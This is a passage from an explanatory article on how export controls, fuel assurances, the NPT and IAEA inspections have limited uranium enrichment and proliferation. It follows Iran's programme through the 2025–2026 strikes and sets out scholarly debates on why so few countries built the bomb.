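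Consensus doesn't guarantee consistency either. In 2008 the United States persuaded the group to exempt India from the same inspection rule, although several smaller members initially objected. A treaty body with majority voting might have acted more firmly in both cases, but Russia and China might not have joined it. The group is weak partly because it includes nearly all the important exporters. It could do little about sellers outside it, such as the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network.

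### Promising to supply fuel

Refusing exports gives a country a reason to build its own enrichment plant. Since the 1970s, governments have also tried to make imported fuel reliable enough that no country needs one. A national plant is usually a poor investment for a country with only a few reactors. According to the World Nuclear Association, enrichment makes up almost half the cost of nuclear fuel but only about 5% of the cost of the electricity, so even much cheaper enrichment would barely lower electricity bills. If foreign supply is secure, a small country that still insists on enriching has to explain why.

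Fuel banks are one form of this promise. The IAEA's bank, at the Ulba plant in Kazakhstan, opened in 2017 and received its first low-enriched uranium in 2019. Governments and NTI paid for it, with support from the investor Warren Buffett. A country can buy from the bank at the market price if it loses its normal supply for political reasons and has a good record with inspectors. The WISE Uranium Project, a website that tracks nuclear sites, gives the bank's capacity as 90 tonnes and that of a Russian reserve at Angarsk, in Siberia, as 120 tonnes. The IAEA's stock is roughly enough to fill one large reactor once, so it could help a single customer through a dispute but couldn't replace a big supplier.

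Shared ownership is the other form. France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran jointly owned Eurodif, a French plant that opened in the 1970s. The partners were entitled to a share of the enriched uranium but had no access to the technology. Urenco keeps its technology from its host countries in a similar way, and Russia opened a centre on the same principle at Angarsk in 2007. The World Nuclear Association argues that joint ownership brings more international scrutiny than a purely national plant is likely to have. It also lets a country invest in enrichment without learning how to do it. The separation can fail, though. Khan took centrifuge designs from a Dutch contractor that worked for Urenco.

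Many buyers distrust these arrangements because the supplier or host can still withhold the fuel. Iran bought its stake in Eurodif under the Shah, but after the 1979 revolution it never received enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. Ukraine became a shareholder in Russia's Angarsk centre and bought enrichment from it, but Russia later invaded Ukraine. The IAEA's fuel bank also depends on a host country and on transit routes that the agency had to arrange through Russia and China. Some developing countries object more broadly that fuel assurances are a way to make them give up a technology that richer countries keep.

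Most countries with reactors have been content to buy enriched uranium. Reactors operate in 31 countries, according to Yellow Cake, but only about a dozen countries enrich uranium. The ordinary market probably explains this more than fuel banks do, because buyers can switch between several competing sellers. Assured supply therefore works best for countries that already trust the market, and is least useful to a government that expects sanctions or wants the option of building a weapon.

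A country that distrusts foreign suppliers may want its own enrichment plant without wanting nuclear weapons. The United States already has nuclear weapons and can buy enriched uranium from its allies, yet it is spending about $2.7 billion on domestic enrichment because it no longer wants to depend on Russia. A smaller country can give the same reason for building a plant, and other governments then have to judge whether that is its real reason.

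## How do treaties and inspections restrain enrichment?

Treaties and inspections allow most countries to enrich uranium but require them to do it openly, so that other governments have some warning if a civilian plant begins to serve a weapons programme. Nearly every country has accepted this arrangement by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA sends inspectors to check that members keep their promises. Iran has been the hardest recent test. Until June 2025, inspectors could say how much highly enriched uranium Iran had, almost to the kilogram. Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants that month, and the IAEA has since been unable to confirm how much of the uranium Iran has or where it is.

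### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons for the time being. Every other member promises never to make or acquire any, and lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all its nuclear material.

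In return, members without weapons receive access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. That promise has no deadline and no inspectors check it, which members without weapons have complained about for decades. The treaty also doesn't require the five to accept inspection of their own plants, although all of them have volunteered some.

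About 190 countries belong to the treaty. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three have nuclear weapons. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A country can therefore learn to enrich uranium while complying with the treaty and leave later, which is one reason other governments worry about enrichment plants that break no rules.

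The IAEA opened in 1957, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty existed. President Eisenhower had proposed it in 1953, both to share civilian nuclear technology and to limit the spread of weapons. Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian of the agency, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that governments chose the controls on nuclear technology that enough countries would accept, rather than the most foolproof ones. A ban on national enrichment plants would have been simpler to police than a system of inspections, but many of the countries that joined would not have agreed to it.

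### Is there a right to enrich?

The treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but doesn't mention enrichment. Iran and many developing countries argue that the right covers every step of making reactor fuel. They can point to Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons and enrich uranium without facing sanctions. American governments have long replied that the treaty contains no specific right to enrich, and that the general right depends on keeping the promise not to seek weapons. The United States has also asked some partners to agree by contract not to enrich, as the United Arab Emirates did in 2009.

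Iran has the stronger argument about the treaty's text, since the negotiators could have banned enrichment and did not. But the right to enrich applies only to a country that is keeping its other promises, and the UN Security Council can impose stricter duties than the treaty does. From 2006 it ordered Iran to suspend enrichment, so for much of the past twenty years Iran's legal position has depended more on those orders than on the treaty.

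Röhrlich observes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have centred on disagreement about where peaceful use ends. In her account, countries set that limit by negotiation and can renegotiate it.

### The 2026 review conference

Members meet about every five years to review how the treaty is working. In 2026, diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks. On 22 May the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced that they had failed to reach consensus on the eight-page draft of a final statement, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Delegates disputed several passages, but Viet singled out a sentence stating that "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping it, while Iran refused to accept it and objected that the drafters had removed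 an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites.

The 11th Review Conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to fail. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to mentions of its occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes, even though they can't ignore them. Six months later, members were still divided over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, according to Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*.

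Viet called a third failure "disastrous". It has no legal effect, because the final statement is a political document and the treaty's duties continue without it. Members kept their inspectors after the failures of 2015 and 2022, and none left the treaty. Failure does, however, damage the treaty's ability to develop. When one determined member can block a non-binding statement, a proposal to make stronger inspections compulsory has little chance.

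### How inspectors check what a country declares

IAEA safeguards work much like a financial audit. A country first declares its nuclear sites, their designs and the nuclear material it holds. Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location in Tehran, according to the IAEA's June 2026 report to its governing board, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*.

Each site then keeps accounts of its uranium. The operator takes the amount present at the start of a period, adds what has arrived and subtracts what has left. The result should match the amount on site at the end, but it never matches exactly, because measuring instruments have small errors and some material sticks to equipment. Inspectors have to judge whether a gap is too large for these causes to explain. Larger plants can have larger gaps from these causes, so accounting alone can't rule out a small theft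 from a large stock.

Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor material between visits. After measuring the contents of a container, an inspector can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, the inspector doesn't have to measure everything again. Cameras record what moves in and out. The IAEA calls this unbroken monitoring "continuity of knowledge". If it breaks, inspectors have to measure the whole stock again and use records kept by others to reconstruct what happened during the gap.

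Inspectors also visit in person. They count and weigh containers, take samples, and compare the building with the declared design. At an enrichment plant, they check that the operator has not enriched uranium above the declared level. They also wipe surfaces and send the dust to laboratories, where specialists can find uranium particles too small to see and measure their enrichment.

Inspectors' findings go to the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, who reports to a board of 35 countries. The board can find a country in breach of its safeguards agreement and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The inspectors can't seize uranium or close a plant, so inspections restrain a government only if it expects other governments to act on the findings.

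### What Iraq's secret programme changed

The IAEA gained its inspection powers in stages, often after a failure. In its early years, the agency inspected only plants and fuel that a supplier had sold on condition of inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty extended inspection to all the nuclear material in a member country, but in practice inspectors went mainly where the country said the material was.

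Iraq was a treaty member with regular inspections, but it exploited the fact that inspectors checked only declared buildings and had no routine way to look into others. Some of the secret enrichment work that came to light after the 1991 Gulf War had taken place at a site they were already visiting. In 1992, laboratory results contradicted North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. The IAEA asked to see two more sites, and North Korea refused.

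After Iraq, the board began asking countries for earlier notice of new plants. Under the original rule, a government normally had to submit the design at least 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the building might be nearly complete. The newer rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the government decides to build. Iran stopped applying it in February 2021. According to the IAEA, Iran is the only country with significant nuclear activities and a full safeguards agreement that doesn't apply it.

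The larger change was the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that the board approved as a model in 1997. Besides its nuclear material, a country that adopts it also reports on activities such as uranium mining, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice to check for undeclared work. Well over a hundred countries have brought a protocol into force, but Brazil has long declined to sign one.

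Ordinary safeguards let inspectors conclude that a country has not diverted the material it declared, but inspectors need the Additional Protocol to conclude with any confidence that the country has no undeclared material elsewhere. Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally twice, first until 2006 and later for a period that ended in February 2021. The IAEA reports that until Iran applies the protocol again, the agency can't give "credible assurance" that Iran has no hidden material or activities.

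Even the wider access has limits. Routine inspections found neither of Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. An exiled opposition group revealed Natanz to the public in 2002, and the American, British and French leaders announced Fordow, which was dug into a mountain, in 2009. Inspectors are much better at following up a lead than at searching a large country without one. They also have little authority over weapons work that involves no nuclear material.

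### Why diplomats bargain over breakout time

Breakout time is the estimated time a country would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb, starting from the uranium and machines it already has. It gets shorter if the country adds machines, improves them or stockpiles partly enriched uranium. The stockpile matters a great deal because most of the work of enrichment comes early.

The breakout estimate is useful in negotiations because it combines several technical limits into a single number that politicians can understand. A government that wants more centrifuges can accept a smaller stock of enriched uranium in exchange, and both sides can see how the trade changes the breakout time. Other governments can also compare breakout time with the time they need to respond, which includes the time for inspectors to notice and report a change and for governments to agree on what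 to do. If that takes months, a breakout time of a year leaves room to act, but with a breakout time of a week, the country may have enough material for a weapon before the inspectors report the change.

Before the 2015 agreement, American officials estimated Iran's breakout time at two or three months. They designed the agreement to keep it at a year or more for a decade. In July 2024, Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, estimated the breakout time at one or two weeks.

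The breakout estimate covers only the time needed to produce the uranium, not the time needed to build a weapon and a means of delivering it. It usually assumes that the country would use plants the inspectors know about, although a cautious government might prefer a secret one. It also measures ability rather than intention. In March 2025 American intelligence agencies still judged that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, although its breakout time was very short.

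### The 2015 agreement and its collapse

Iran reached the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action in July 2015 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, a level suitable for power stations, and to keep only a small stock. It also removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges and stopped enriching at Fordow. Most of these limits were to last 10 or 15 years. In exchange, the other parties lifted many of their sanctions. The agreement allowed Iran to enrich uranium without settling whether it had a right to do so.

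Inspectors gained more access than ordinary safeguards allow. Iran resumed applying the Additional Protocol, and the IAEA could monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. This made a secret plant harder to equip, because inspectors could keep count of the centrifuges before Iran installed them.

For more than two years the IAEA reported that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits. In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement and began to restore American sanctions. He objected to real gaps in the agreement, which let the limits expire and did not cover Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups abroad. Iran stayed within the limits for another year and then began to exceed them in steps.

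| Date | Iran's highest enrichment level | Inspectors' access |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to mid-2019 | 3.67% | Declared sites, centrifuge workshops and wider access under the Additional Protocol |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | As before |
| January 2021 | 20% | As before |
| April 2021 | 60% | Declared sites, but no centrifuge workshops and no Additional Protocol |
| Since June 2025 | Unknown | Some undamaged sites, no bombed ones |

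Iran reduced inspectors' access in February 2021, about two months before it began enriching uranium to 60%. For a time it let some of the IAEA's monitoring equipment keep running but withheld the recordings. According to Crisis Group, IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi warned the agency's board later that year that his confidence in continuity of knowledge had been falling and had recently fallen much further. The agency has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since.

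Inspectors measured the rise in Iran's enrichment, and the IAEA reported it publicly every few months. Iran is the only treaty member without nuclear weapons to have enriched uranium to 60%. It could do this openly because the agreement's main penalty for breaking the limits was the return of sanctions, and the United States had already restored its own.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing since 2019 to explain signs of nuclear material at several undeclared places. Western officials suspect that uranium traces from undeclared sites are evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme has always been peaceful.

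On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the fighting ended two days later. The strikes destroyed one of the three enrichment plants then operating and at least badly damaged the other two, according to Al-Monitor's *Verifying Iran's enriched uranium stock long overdue, IAEA report says* (2025).

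The IAEA stopped inspecting when the strikes began and withdrew its staff by the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. Iran cited safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But Grossi had told the board on the first day of the strikes that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, and had recalled earlier IAEA resolutions treating such attacks as a breach of international law.

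Diplomacy nearly restored the inspections. In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, signed an agreement on how inspectors would return. Later that month the UN sanctions that the 2015 agreement had suspended came back into force. *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* (Davenport, 2025) reports that President Masoud Pezeshkian called the move "unfair, unjust, and illegal". Russia's delegate argued that the sanctions never validly returned and that the resolution behind the 2015 agreement expired on 18 October 2025, according to *Non-proliferation*, a United Nations transcript of a Security Council meeting. On 20 November the IAEA's board passed another resolution demanding information, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated the same day.

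By then inspectors had visited some of the 13 facilities the strikes had missed, but none of the seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material. In February 2026 the IAEA saw in commercial satellite images that vehicles were regularly using the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused.

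### The war of 2026 and the missing uranium

Grossi attended indirect talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026. Two days after the second round, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the IAEA stopped all inspections there. Satellite images in March showed damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. Inspectors returned to Iran at the start of June, but only to the Bushehr nuclear power station.

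The IAEA's figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60% is still 440.9 kg, its estimate for 13 June 2025. The figure was good for that day, since inspectors had verified 432.9 kg and the IAEA estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. News reports still often quote it as the amount Iran has now, but EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) points out that it is a historical estimate. The IAEA can't establish how much of the uranium remains, what form it is in or where it is.

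In March 2026 Grossi said the agency believed a significant amount of the uranium was in the Isfahan tunnels. In April he told reporters that inspectors had sealed about 440 kg on their last visit and needed to check that the seals were still in place (UN News, 2026). Inspectors have to reach the seals to confirm that nobody has touched the uranium.

The IAEA doesn't know exactly where Iran's fourth enrichment plant is or whether it holds nuclear material. On 13 November 2026, the agency told its members that it was "increasingly concerned" that Iran had not allowed an inspection, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnel complex, and Iran says the plant was also attacked. There is no public evidence that it has ever operated, but inspectors can't rule it out. They also don't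 know how many centrifuges Iran has. Any estimate of Iran's breakout time now depends largely on guesses about these unknowns.

### Who ended the inspections?

The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that Iran's duties under its safeguards agreement continue in all circumstances, including after an attack. They made this case in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), a joint statement to the IAEA's board that September. Iran had supplied no information about its nuclear material in the period under review, and the IAEA had found no technical or safety reason why inspectors could not visit the bombed sites. The four governments added that the board had waited more than a year after its June 2025 finding before taking the next step.

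On 9 September 2026 the board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, Russia, China and Niger voted against, and eight abstained. The Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any measure and had joined Iran in condemning the resolution, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

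Iran blames the attackers. It told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November its ambassador, Reza Najafi, argued that holding Iran responsible reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV. Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement.

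Part of Iran's case is strong. Inspectors were working in the country until the day the bombing began, and the IAEA itself withdrew them. The attacks of 2026 came during negotiations. In the week of the September vote, American forces destroyed five Iranian oil tankers, so Iran's fear of further strikes was reasonable. Iran may well suspect that if it tells inspectors where its uranium is, the people who want to bomb it will find out too.

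But the attacks don't fully explain Iran's lack of cooperation. Iran had dropped the Additional Protocol more than four years before them, and the board's June 2025 finding concerned conduct going back to 2019. The danger at bombed sites also doesn't explain why Iran has kept inspectors away from most of the sites that weren't bombed. In February 2026 the IAEA offered to examine the Isfahan plant's design at an office in Tehran, where nobody would have had to enter a damaged building, but Iran still didn't agree. Most likely, the attacks gave Iran a serious reason to withhold information and also made that information more valuable in negotiations.

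### What bombing did to the inspectors' knowledge

Inspectors watched Iran enrich uranium to 60% for four years but could not stop it. The strikes in June 2025 disabled all three plants known to have been operating. A supporter of the strikes can fairly argue that accurate reports about a growing stock of nearly weapon-grade uranium offered little protection.

The bombing left Iran with less enrichment machinery, but it also caused inspectors to lose track of the uranium, which is harder to destroy. Before the strikes, other governments knew the size of the stock and which sites held it, and would probably have learned quickly if Iran had begun to use it. Now they have to rely on satellite images and intelligence, neither of which can measure what is in a closed container underground.

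Inspectors' access had been shrinking since 2021 and might have kept shrinking without the strikes. Iran's record also suggests that a country is more likely to keep admitting inspectors while it gets something in return. Inspectors had the most access between 2016 and 2018, when Iran was receiving sanctions relief in exchange, and Iran began to reduce that access after the relief ended.

To recover the lost knowledge, inspectors would have to find and measure the uranium, some of which may lie under rubble, and compare it with Iran's account of what has happened since June 2025. In November 2026 the IAEA proposed "incremental steps" that would let inspectors back gradually, according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). Grossi told the board on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous three months had been at Bushehr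 (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Grossi supports a new agreement between Iran and the United States, but has said that the 2015 text can't be its basis because Iran's programme has changed too much.

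## What has kept enrichment from spreading further?

Politics has probably done more than technology to keep enrichment and nuclear weapons from spreading. Most countries with the industry to build a bomb decided they were better off without one, and countries that only wanted reactor fuel could buy it. Export controls have mainly slowed the few governments that did want a weapon, several of which also mismanaged their scientists. Researchers disagree about how much the controls have helped, partly because nobody can observe what a country would have done without them.

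### The forecasts that failed

Early experts expected many countries to get the bomb. *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf, 2009) reviewed six decades of American intelligence estimates and outside studies, and found that an overwhelming majority of those written between 1949 and 1964 treated the spread of nuclear weapons as inevitable. Denis Healey, who later became Britain's defence minister, wrote in 1960 that no country had yet "resisted the temptation" to make atomic weapons once it could. But two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, and described it as hostile to having one.

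In 1960 the National Planning Association, an American research group, ranked countries by their industry and technology and concluded that 12 could produce nuclear weapons within five years. In February 1963 Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told President Kennedy that at least eight more countries might have them within a decade. A month later Kennedy warned publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Beaton had been an optimist, but after China's first nuclear test in 1964 he thought the number could reach 32 by 1995.

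Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six and then dismantled them.

Forecasters overestimated how many countries would build a bomb, although Yusuf notes that their lists included every country that eventually did. Of the eight countries McNamara named, China, India, Israel and South Africa built one, but Australia, Japan, Sweden and West Germany did not, although all four had advanced industries. After India's test in 1974, the CIA named ten more countries with the potential and incentive to follow, but only Pakistan and South Africa did.

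Yusuf thinks the early forecasters went wrong mainly by treating technology as the driving force and neglecting whether a government wanted the bomb. The Defense Department's 1963 memo was more careful. It listed reasons why countries might hold back, including cost, lack of military need, legal restrictions, foreign reactions and moral pressure, according to Squassoni's *The Next Fifty Years of Nuclear Proliferation* (2021). Kennedy didn't mention these reasons when he gave his much larger number.

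Analysts also underestimated particular countries. Five days before the Soviet Union's first test in August 1949, an American intelligence report still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium because they thought Chinese enrichment was years behind, but it used highly enriched uranium. Even after such surprises, they kept assuming that history was moving towards more nuclear states, as Pelopidas observes in *On Fatalism in Nuclear Proliferation Studies*.

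Several of the dozen or so countries that enrich uranium have no nuclear weapons. *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe 2015) finds that only a handful of countries have ever acquired the technology to make bomb material, and that for fifty years they have tended to put off building the bomb or give it up. We therefore need to explain both why so few countries learned to enrich uranium and why so many of those that did learn did not go on to build weapons.

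### A. Q. Khan and the failure of secrecy

One possible explanation is that governments kept the technology from spreading. The worst failure of that policy began inside a company, when Khan, who worked for Urenco's Dutch contractor in the early 1970s, took centrifuge know-how to Pakistan's nuclear programme. The secrecy Western governments had agreed on gave little protection against an employee the contractor trusted with the work.

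Khan later ran a private network that sold nuclear technology to other governments. According to Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons. The suppliers' licensing rules did little to stop private dealers in countries with few export controls or little interest in enforcing them.

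The network became public knowledge in 2003, and Libya gave up its weapons programme that December. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

Governments tightened the rules after each shock. Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade, writes in Squassoni's collection that India's 1974 test and Khan's theft, which came at about the same time, pushed supplier governments to assess the risks of each nuclear technology more rigorously. Those assessments still underlie the export guidelines.

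In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which obliges every country, not only members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, to control exports that could help terrorists or other private groups get weapons of mass destruction. Early (2020) argues in *Article Review 136* that the resolution has also made it harder for governments to obtain dual-use goods for weapons programmes.

The new rules could block further exports but could not undo the theft, because a government can't take back know-how that has already left the country. Pakistan used centrifuges to enrich the uranium for its first bombs.

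### How much have export controls achieved?

The best evidence that controls have limited the spread of enrichment is the change in nuclear trade after 1974. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the logic of the nuclear market*, analyses suppliers as competitors. If several countries want to sell reactors and fuel technology, a buyer can play them off against each other and obtain sensitive technology as part of the deal. If the great powers agree to limit such sales, the buyer has few other suppliers. Gheorghe argues that such agreement is easiest when one power dominates the world and hardest when there are several strong rivals.

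In Gheorghe's study of 1939 to 2014, transfers of technology for enriching uranium or separating plutonium fell steeply after 1974, as did the number of countries pursuing weapons or keeping the option open. *Market of Doom*, Gheorghe's book on the same subject, uses China, India and Israel as examples of countries that exploited commercial rivalry early in the Cold War. Brazil and Iraq came later and faced suppliers who had agreed to restrict exports. Brazil fits this pattern less well because West Germany still agreed to sell it enrichment technology.

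Early accepts that the balance of power matters but thinks the decline has simpler explanations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, export rules and norms all grew stronger in the same years, and supplier governments learned from experience. The United States had promoted nuclear technology abroad in the 1950s, before it understood the risk, and Early doubts that any supplier will be so generous again. He would regard Gheorghe's theory as the better one if transfers rise sharply over the 10 to 20 years after his 2020 review, as rivalry between the great powers returns.

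Gheorghe and Early mainly disagree about why suppliers became more cautious. Neither settles how many countries would have built a bomb if suppliers had not become more cautious. Gheorghe offers the nuclear market as the reason there are nine nuclear states instead of 25 or more, but Kennedy's forecast of 25 took little account of whether governments wanted the bomb. Canada and Japan never tried to build one, so export controls didn't stop them. A country that chose not to build a weapon counts as a success for export controls only if there is evidence that the controls affected its choice.

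A fairer test is whether controls changed the outcome for governments that did want a weapon. Such governments have relied heavily on illicit imports for decades. *Preventing Black-Market Trade in Nuclear Technology* (Bunn, Malin and colleagues, 2018) concludes that nobody can stop this trade completely, but that blocking purchases has sometimes slowed programmes and raised their costs. The delay gives diplomats more time to persuade a government to stop.

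Even critics of relying on controls accept that they cause delay. Scott Kemp, whose work on centrifuges is the main challenge to the policy, agrees that controls can force a country to develop its own machines and spend time solving problems that a supplier would already have solved. He also agrees that they can keep it from building high-performance centrifuges. Jenkins, who was Britain's ambassador to the IAEA from 2001 to 2006 and broadly agrees with Kemp, reports these concessions in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*.

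### Skill that documents don't carry

A country that obtains designs and equipment still needs people who can use them. Researchers use the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that comes only from doing the work. Michael Polanyi, the chemist who developed the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell".

Dennis illustrates this with the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator invented at Berkeley, California. The Berkeley group published many papers about the machine, but physicists elsewhere often couldn't build one without help from someone who had worked there. Even Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the 1930s, brought in a Berkeley graduate when he wanted a cyclotron in Washington. Stolen documents have the same limitation. Soviet spies obtained plans from the Manhattan Project, but the Soviet Union still took four years to build its own nuclear industry,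 slightly longer than the Manhattan Project took.

Tacit knowledge helps explain why Khan was more useful to Pakistan than to Libya. Pakistan gained an engineer who had worked in the centrifuge industry, along with what he had copied. Libya tried to buy a complete system, and Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it.

This barrier can weaken with time. When biologists first learned to copy DNA, each group depended on one technician with "golden hands" who could make the method work. Laboratories now buy machines that do most of the procedure, with much of that skill built in. Something similar may happen with the precise engineering that centrifuges need.

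Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but rarely stops it. This lack therefore has much the same effect as export controls, except that no government has to enforce it.

### Why later weapons projects took longer

Nuclear weapons projects started since 1970 have taken longer and failed more often than earlier ones, which would be surprising if bombs had simply become easier to build. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans (2012) counted 17 countries that made a serious decision to build a bomb. All seven that started before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that started between 1970 and 2010, only three succeeded, taking about 17 years on average. At least half of the ten had definitely failed, and Iran was still an open case when he wrote.

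Hymans blames political interference for the slow spread of enrichment. Enriching uranium or building a bomb requires many skilled people to work carefully for years, and he argues that they work best when leaders respect their professional judgment. In countries with weak institutions, a ruler can dismiss experts, demand impossible deadlines or promote favourites, and nobody can object.

Iraq is one of his main cases. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of the book, describes how Hussein Kamel, a cousin of Saddam Hussein, took over the weapons project in 1987. Kamel abruptly switched from the enrichment method Iraq had been developing to centrifuges, and intimidated scientists with unrealistic deadlines. He also relied on black-market suppliers, which exposed the work to foreign scrutiny. By the end of the Gulf War in 1991, the project had lasted ten years and cost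 a billion dollars, but the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium.

Yugoslavia's nuclear programme suffered from poor organisation and lost scientists to the West. When its ruler, Tito, ordered a bomb in 1974, his generals failed to produce one. China did much better. Mao Zedong badly wanted the bomb, but he let Nie Rongzhen, an unusually able organiser, run the project with little interference.

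In Hymans's account, the difficulty of enrichment doesn't explain the slowdown, though many experts think enriching uranium is harder than producing plutonium. Apart from the United States, which used both, six countries built their first bomb with plutonium and three (China, Pakistan and South Africa) with highly enriched uranium. China and Pakistan were among the poorest countries ever to build a bomb, and South Africa's project was the only really efficient one launched after 1970. Lack of nuclear experience doesn't explain the slowdown either. Most of the later projects began in countries that had already run a research reactor for years, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had not done before starting theirs.

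Hymans's figures are weaker evidence for bad management than his case histories are. The average for projects after 1970 rests on only three successes, one of which, North Korea's, took 29 years. Some projects ended for other reasons, such as Israel's bombing of Syria's suspected reactor in 2007 and American pressure on South Korea. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also took effect in 1970, and export controls tightened soon afterwards, so comparing projects before and after that year can't separate poor management from outside obstacles. Hymans considers the treaty, alliances, military threats and money as alternative explanations, and finds all of them useful but not sufficient.

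In Iraq, poor management and export controls probably made each other's effects worse. The controls forced the project to make its own equipment, which a well-run project would have handled better, and left it less able to survive Kamel's mistakes. Hymans is therefore persuasive about why some determined governments failed, though he doesn't try to explain why most governments never started.

### Kemp's case for looking at motives

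Kemp gives technology a much smaller role. He studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He also used studies that the American and British governments had once kept secret. He concluded that technology was a real barrier at first, but that this barrier gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

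Most of the countries Kemp studied developed centrifuges without outside help. Several did so with only modest resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). Some of the countries that succeeded alone, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a bomb. Kemp believes most of these were content to have the ability in case they needed it later.

He therefore wants governments to put less effort into restricting technology and more into addressing the reasons a country might want a weapon. If a government fears attack, others should try to reduce the threat. If it wants prestige, they should make seeking a bomb bring disgrace instead. Some of the Manhattan Project's own scientists, including Niels Bohr and Robert Oppenheimer, had already warned that controls could be only a temporary hurdle. Jenkins quotes the view that lasting protection "can only come from the political organization of the world".

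Kemp's evidence of what countries could do is strong, but there are reasons for caution. The director of a national programme may prefer to play down foreign help. Building a basic centrifuge is also only the start of a weapons programme, and Kemp himself says that some governments still find it hard to run a large research project. Libya is his clearest example, and Iraq is a possible second. Pakistan's programme, the most successful recent centrifuge programme to produce a bomb, began with stolen know-how.

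Weapons programmes have kept buying illegally from abroad, which is also puzzling if so many countries can do the work themselves. They probably buy because it is quicker or produces better machines. If so, Kemp is right that controls can't stop a capable and patient government, but Bunn and colleagues are right that blocking its purchases slows it down.

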